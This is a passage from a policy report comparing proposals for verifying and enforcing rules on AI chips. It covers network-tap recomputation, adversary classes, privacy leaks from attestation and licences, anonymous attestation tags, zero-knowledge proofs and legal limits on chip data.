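Location checks and Fleet Intelligence both depend on a key inside NVIDIA's chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, assumes that a rival state will never trust such a key. Its design, meant for a treaty between countries such as the United States and China, monitors existing AI chips from the outside with the network taps and random recomputation described earlier. The taps copy the data passing between the operator's servers and give the verifier,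 here the other side in the treaty, only signed hashes. When the verifier picks some hashes to check, the operator must put the matching data into a sealed computer system with no outside connection. That system reruns the work, checks it against the treaty's rules and releases only the kind of answer both sides agreed on in advance.

The taps record each piece of work, down to a single run of a model, because Cankaya expects treaties to include rules that can't be checked from totals. For example, a treaty might allow only approved models or ban certain uses of them, and the usage allowance could not enforce either rule.

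The paper treats any chip made by the other side as untrustworthy, even after an inspection, so several taps from different supply chains calculate the same hashes. A mismatch exposes a faulty or compromised tap, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. Tampering with a tap is also riskier than tampering with a chip that sends no reports, because if the operator disables the tap, the verifier notices that the hashes have stopped. To stay hidden, the operator has to keep producing false hashes that will survive a later check.

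The drawback of this arrangement is that it requires physical security. Cankaya thinks it is unlikely that tampering by a highly capable opponent using unknown methods can be reliably detected in the near future, if ever. The design therefore relies on continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, using cameras, sensors and perhaps guards of varied backgrounds. Inspectors also check random samples of the equipment, and seals serve only as an additional layer.

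Cankaya wants both sides to be able to install the system within weeks or months, without waiting for new chips. The target cost is less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the fleet of 100,000 chips, worth about $3 billion, that is less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. These figures are goals, not estimates from a working system. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. One open question is how much hidden computing would matter.

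### Ansari's three classes of adversary

Ansari's April 2026 paper also gives up on perfect protection, but keeps more of the security inside the chip. It argues that "tamper-proof" is the wrong target because the answer depends on who is tampering, and it divides opponents into three classes:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence costs or reporting. Ansari expects them mostly to attack software, for example by changing poorly protected firmware or disguising their work. Existing protections such as secure boot can in principle deal with this.
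- **Well-resourced non-state actors** operate where the law is weak. They can attack hardware, for example by disturbing a chip's voltage or measuring its power use to learn its secrets, but only on selected chips.
- **States** have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits. Ansari considers this too slow and expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. The greater danger is that a state could plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would then be in every chip of that production run.

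The tamper-evident standard is based on the view that a chip rule is good enough if breaking it would cost the first two classes more than obeying it, and if an attack by a state would leave evidence that inspectors could find later. For cooperative companies in the near term, Ansari suggests adapting the counters that chips already have. Treaties would need something stronger, such as flexHEG's enclosed second processor.

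Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for protection against voltage attacks and power measurements. The criticism is fair but probably doesn't rule out the design, because doubling the size of all 10,000 blocks would raise their share of an H100's transistors only from about 0.5% to 1%.

The attacks on secure enclaves are a bigger problem for the three classes, because any commercial company could afford the physical attacks of 2025. The tamper-evident standard also doesn't address the danger that Ansari ranks highest for states. If the weakness was already in the chip when it left the factory, an attacker doesn't have to open the enclosure, and an inspector will find the seal intact. Cankaya's system avoids that problem because it doesn't rely on the AI chip's own security, but it needs permanent guards, while Ansari's standard needs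 only occasional inspections.

### Who each proposal expects to cheat

The proposals are hard to rank because they target different opponents. A check that works against a dealer who relabels boxes may be useless against a government.

| Proposal | Commercial operators | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Will report credible evidence of diversion | The main target: smugglers who hide where chips have gone | A destination to keep chips out of |
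| CSET's location checks | May have conflicts of interest, so a third party runs the servers | Face higher costs and leave leads for inspectors | May be able to fake a location |
| Fleet Intelligence | Will install the software in order to keep buying chips | Show up, if at all, as chips that don't report | Beyond what one company can stop |
| MIRI's system | May be working with their government | Not treated separately | Rivals with the best hacking skills in the world |
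| Ansari's standard | Mostly attack software | Can attack selected chips physically | Can edit a few chips or weaken a whole production run |

The operator of the 100,000-chip fleet, a frontier AI developer, doesn't fit neatly into any of these columns. It is a commercial company, but it can afford the laboratories and specialists that Ansari associates with the other two classes. It also has no need to smuggle chips, since it may lawfully own every one and keep each at its registered address. Checks under the Chip Security Act or through Fleet Intelligence would reveal nothing wrong, even if the developer had defeated a usage limit on all of its chips. MIRI's system might detect the forbidden work, but its level of surveillance was designed for rival states, and a domestic regulator would have trouble justifying it for companies that nobody suspects.

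A developer is easier to punish than a smuggler or a foreign government. It has offices, named executives and a continuing need for new chips, whereas a shell company can vanish after one shipment. A domestic regulator could therefore accept a lower chance of detection than a treaty would need.

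## Do audit features undo the privacy case for local enforcement?

The best argument for enforcing rules inside chips that send no reports is that the regulator has no database for hackers to steal, for a court to demand or for a later government to put to a new use. A developer therefore doesn't have to trust the regulator's computer security or the promises of whoever runs the agency in ten years.

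Petrie and colleagues make a similar argument about states, warning that current ways of checking an AI agreement would require so much openness that they could harm national security and pass technology to rivals. Privacy matters to ordinary people too, because AI chips process their private conversations with chatbots. Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways such governance could fail.

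Even chips that send no reports don't give complete privacy. Operators record each chip's power use and temperature for their own purposes, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that power patterns could reveal training schedules. A court could order an operator to hand over those records. Enforcement without reports avoids creating a second set of records that someone else holds and that covers every operator. An audit feature creates at least part of that second set, and how much depends on what the regulator asks for.

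| What the check reveals | Who learns it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: did the chip or cluster meet one condition? | Whoever asks | At each question |
| Firmware version | The regulator | At each attestation |
| The chip's identity | The regulator, and perhaps the maker when it confirms the chip's certificate | At each attestation, unless the scheme is anonymous |
| Approximate location | Whoever runs the landmark servers | At each signal-delay check |
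| Usage total | The regulator | At each audit or licence renewal |
| Full log, possibly with model weights | Inspectors, or a sealed system that reports only a verdict | At an audit or after an incident |

### How small answers add up

A firmware version is hardly a secret, but a year of daily answers can reveal much more than one. Suppose the regulator asks each of the 1,000 chips at one site for an attestation every day, and the operator may answer at any time within 24 hours. The regulator also sees when each answer arrives and how long a signal takes to reach the site. In this invented example, the answers change over about three months:

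| Days | What the regulator receives | What it could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Answers at scattered times | The chips are doing many separate jobs |
| 31 | The same new driver on every chip within an hour | The operator is preparing one large job |
| 32–91 | All 1,000 answers in the same ten minutes each day | One job occupies the whole cluster and pauses once a day |
| 92–96 | No answers | The cluster is switched off or in transit |
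| 97 | Answers resume, with signals taking 31 milliseconds instead of 8 | The chips have probably moved |

Together, the answers suggest when a training run started, how long it lasted and that the cluster then moved, even though none of them describes the chips' work. Maintenance or a new network route could explain some of the changes in the answers, but a competitor would still find the record valuable. The operator could disguise the training run by having the chips answer at fixed times, whether or not they were busy. It would be harder to disguise the move without making the location check useless.

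Licence renewals reveal more about usage. A licence that covers 12 hours at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second allows about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If requests from the site rise from 600 to 1,900 a day for 60 days, the extra 78,000 licences would cover about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is a fair estimate of the size of the training run, even though the requests are anonymous. The operator could hide the increase by always requesting 2,000 licences a day, but it would then build up a reserve of unused licences that the regulator couldn't take back.

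Gloria Z describes the same problem for people who use AI services. Someone who compares the timing of requests with a machine's traffic volume may be able to identify users without reading their messages. The performance counters that could help a regulator check an operator's declarations can also leak secrets from an enclave.

Cost will probably push regulators towards frequent remote checks. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise said that CSET had simulated more than ten million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them. Once the servers are in place, checking daily costs little more than checking monthly, but it gives the regulator about 30 times as many responses to combine.

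### Proving compliance without showing the work

Petrie and colleagues believe that a chip can prove an operator's compliance without exposing the operator's work. In their flexHEG design, the guarantee processor sealed in with each AI chip has access to the details of that work but releases only a conclusion. The processors in a cluster could combine their figures and sign a statement that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the actual number.

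The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes the same case in an essay proposing a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. It compares the technology to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had travelled. The comparison suits a usage total, since an odometer shows the distance but not the route. The essay isn't independent support for flexHEG, though, because it refers readers to "the author's three-part report" on the design.

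A yes-or-no answer protects the operator only if the regulator can't keep changing the question. Suppose a training run took somewhere between zero and 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The regulator asks whether the total was below half of that, then halves the remaining range with each new question. After ten answers, it knows the total to within 10<sup>26</sup> / 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A rule that fixed the threshold in advance would prevent this.

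But flexHEG's rules are meant to change. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. Depending on the arrangement, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. IFP argues that the hardware "shouldn't be limited to a narrow set of applications", so that it can adapt to new policies. This flexibility is useful if the risks change, but a chip built to reveal one narrow fact could reveal much broader information after its next update. An open-source design would let owners read the new rules, but their chips would stop working if they refused them.

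### Function creep and new attacks

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has already undergone function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within a year it had become a compulsory location check for neoclouds outside the United States.

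Some proposals would go further. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests letting companies export more chips if the chips have security features that can reveal prohibited users, uses, and locations. It recommends metering that detects violations without revealing sensitive data.

The law is also giving regulators reasons to ask for more information. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes US rules issued on 16 November that stop China from renting large quantities of the AI chips it may not buy. Location checks can't enforce those rules, so the obvious next step is to ask who is using the chip. Each of these steps has a reasonable purpose and concerns export controls, so they don't show that a government will use chip data for something unrelated. They do show how quickly checks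 on a chip's location can expand to cover who is using it and for what.

Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location features would give attackers something new to fake or manipulate, and that the resulting data could expose sensitive sites. The first objection applies mainly to designs that add GPS parts or beacons to chips, since signal-delay checks can use the key already inside the chip. The second is harder to dismiss, because a saboteur could use a list of data centres no matter who compiled it.

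### Clipper, the H20 and trust

Opponents of controls on chips often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The government later abandoned the programme amid strong opposition.

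Clipper was far more intrusive than attestation or a location check, because it gave the government access to what people said. Still, audit features could share its problems with security and trust. Clipper's access feature failed against the users it was meant to control, and its existence made people reluctant to use the device.

In 2025 China made a similar accusation about NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. China's internet regulator said unnamed US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* (CPO Magazine) reports that the regulator demanded documents from the company.

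NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that any built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", citing the Clipper chip. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He distinguished such hardware from optional software that customers know about and control.

The parking-brake comparison fits the usage allowance but not attestation, which can't stop a chip. NVIDIA's distinction between optional software and hardware controls has also become less clear since the company made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers, who know about it but can no longer freely refuse it.

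An audit feature can reduce trust in a company before anyone has built it. The tracking bill in Congress appears to have added to China's concerns about the H20, according to Transformer. China may also have wanted to encourage sales of its own chips. The complaint doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, but NVIDIA couldn't easily disprove the accusation because outsiders can't fully inspect its hardware and closed-source firmware.

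Secret tracking makes such suspicions more plausible. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The trackers were in the shipments rather than the chips, but that may not reassure a foreign buyer.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison with Clipper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check needs no new hardware and can't read the data on a chip. It also says that the process would be public, whereas Clipper used secret algorithms, and that the software would show a chip's position only to within about 50 miles (80 km). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a signal-delay check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

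These are good answers to the charge that the Act would expose what chips compute. Two of the Fund's other points are weaker. It says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act does not require them. It also says that owners would control the location software. That protects their privacy, but a dishonest owner could switch the software off and blame a fault.

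### Attestation without a name

Anonymous attestation keeps the regulator from linking one chip's answers, because it proves only that some genuine chip answered. The security chips in many ordinary computers support a version of it. For an AI chip it could work like this:

1. The chip generates a secret number. The maker confirms that the chip is genuine and certifies the number without seeing it.
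2. When the regulator sends a nonce, the chip signs it together with measurements of its firmware. It also proves that it has a valid certificate, without showing the certificate.
3. The regulator checks the answer with a public key that covers the whole group of chips. It can't tell whether two answers came from the same chip or from different ones.

That last property protects privacy but makes cheating easy. Suppose an operator has unlocked 32 of the 1,000 chips at a site. If the regulator sends 1,000 requests, the operator can have 32 of the locked chips answer twice, and the regulator will receive 1,000 valid answers. With one stolen secret, the operator could even answer for the whole fleet.

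A tag that changes every week solves most of this problem. The regulator publishes a number *h* for the week, and each chip with a secret number *s* includes in its answer

tag = *h*<sup>*s*</sup> mod *p*

where *p* is a large prime number and "mod" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The chip also proves that it calculated the tag from its certified secret. A toy version with *p* = 23 gives these tags:

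| Chip | Secret | Tag in week 1 (*h* = 5) | Tag in week 2 (*h* = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 15 |

If chip A answers twice in week 1, the regulator sees the tag 8 twice and counts one chip. In week 2 it sees 4 and 15, but it can't tell which belongs to the chip that sent 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, but a real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long. The regulator has to use the same *h* at every site, because otherwise a chip at one site could answer again for a chip at another.

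In the example, the regulator would now count 968 chips instead of 1,000. It would know that 32 were missing, but not which ones, so it couldn't compare them with repair records. It also couldn't tell whether the same 32 chips were missing every week, which would be suspicious, or whether different chips were breaking down. At the failure rate estimated earlier, about 48 chips in the fleet of 100,000 fail each day. If each repair took a week, around 336 chips would be out for repair at any time, and another 32 missing chips would be easy to overlook.

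If chips kept the same tags for three months, the regulator could notice one that disappeared partway through, but it could also follow every other chip for that time. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry, but the registry would be much less useful if the regulator couldn't match the chips' answers to its entries. Inspectors could still visit a site where the count was low and check the serial numbers there.

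A trusted body could also hold a key that reveals which chip sent an answer, and use it only with a court's permission. This would make missing chips easier to trace, but it would also bring back part of Clipper's arrangement, because anyone who stole or misused the key could identify the chips behind years of supposedly anonymous answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

Anonymous attestation relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that its chips' combined usage was below a limit. Each chip would sign a scrambled version of its total that the operator couldn't later change. The operator would then show that the hidden totals added up to less than the limit. The proof takes fairly little computation because it involves only simple arithmetic on a few numbers per chip.

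Proving that a particular AI model produced a particular output costs far more, because the proof has to cover the model's entire calculation. Gloria Z says that this slows the running of a model by "several orders of magnitude", and IFP calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Neither gives a measured figure. The table shows what two possible slowdowns would mean:

| Slowdown | Proving an answer that took one chip 10 seconds | Proving a 90-day training run on the same chips |
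|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.8 hours | About 250 years |
| 10,000 times | 28 hours | About 2,500 years |

Proving a whole training run is clearly impractical at these speeds, but a regulator may need proofs for only a small sample of a model's answers. If the operator has committed to all of its answers in advance, 300 random proofs would be as likely to expose false ones as the 300 recomputed jobs described earlier. Even with a 10,000-fold slowdown, 300 proofs would take about 350 chip-days, or 0.35% of the 100,000-chip fleet's daily capacity. The slowdown is therefore a weaker objection to spot checks than to proving whole training runs, provided somebody can make the method work for frontier models.

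Recomputing a result inside a secure enclave takes much less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof, but the regulator has to trust the enclave. A zero-knowledge proof lets the regulator check the calculation without that trust, but it doesn't show that the operator supplied true figures or declared all of its work. If an unlocked chip signs a false usage total, the operator can produce a valid proof about that total, so the regulator still needs a counter that the operator can't change.

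### Limits on purpose, storage and access

Laws can restrict the use of whatever information the cryptography doesn't hide. They can limit the purposes it serves, how long anyone keeps it and who may see it. Each kind of limit protects against different harms:

| Legal limit | Leaks | Court demands | New uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No protection | Some, if the law bars other uses in court | Good protection until lawmakers change the purpose |
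| Storage | Only recent data can leak | Nothing left to hand over after deletion | Protects old data but not future data |
| Access | Fewer people can leak it | Little protection | Other agencies have to ask first |

Storage limits come closest to the original privacy argument, because they destroy the record. If the regulator kept daily answers from 100,000 chips for five years, it would have about 180 million of them. Under a three-hour deletion rule like the one for EU tachographs, it would hold only about 12,500 at a time if the answers arrived evenly through the day. But the regulator could not then notice that a chip had been missing for months, or re-examine old records with better tools. It could compromise by deleting the detailed answers and keeping a weekly count for each site.

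The Chip Security Act's supporters rely mainly on limiting the government's access to location data. Companies would keep the data and report only credible evidence of diversion. The government would have no live feed, but companies that profit from selling chips would be the first to judge whether evidence is credible. McGuire says December's congressional hearings on NVIDIA illustrated the risks of outsourcing export enforcement to private companies. An independent body could hold the data instead, but it would need strong security and protection from pressure by the companies and the government.

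A US developer could ask a US court to enforce any of these limits. A Chinese operator would have much less reason to rely on them, since Congress could change the law and US agencies might have other ways to track its chips. For a treaty between rivals, chips that can respond only to queries both sides have agreed on would be safer, even if that makes the rules harder to update.
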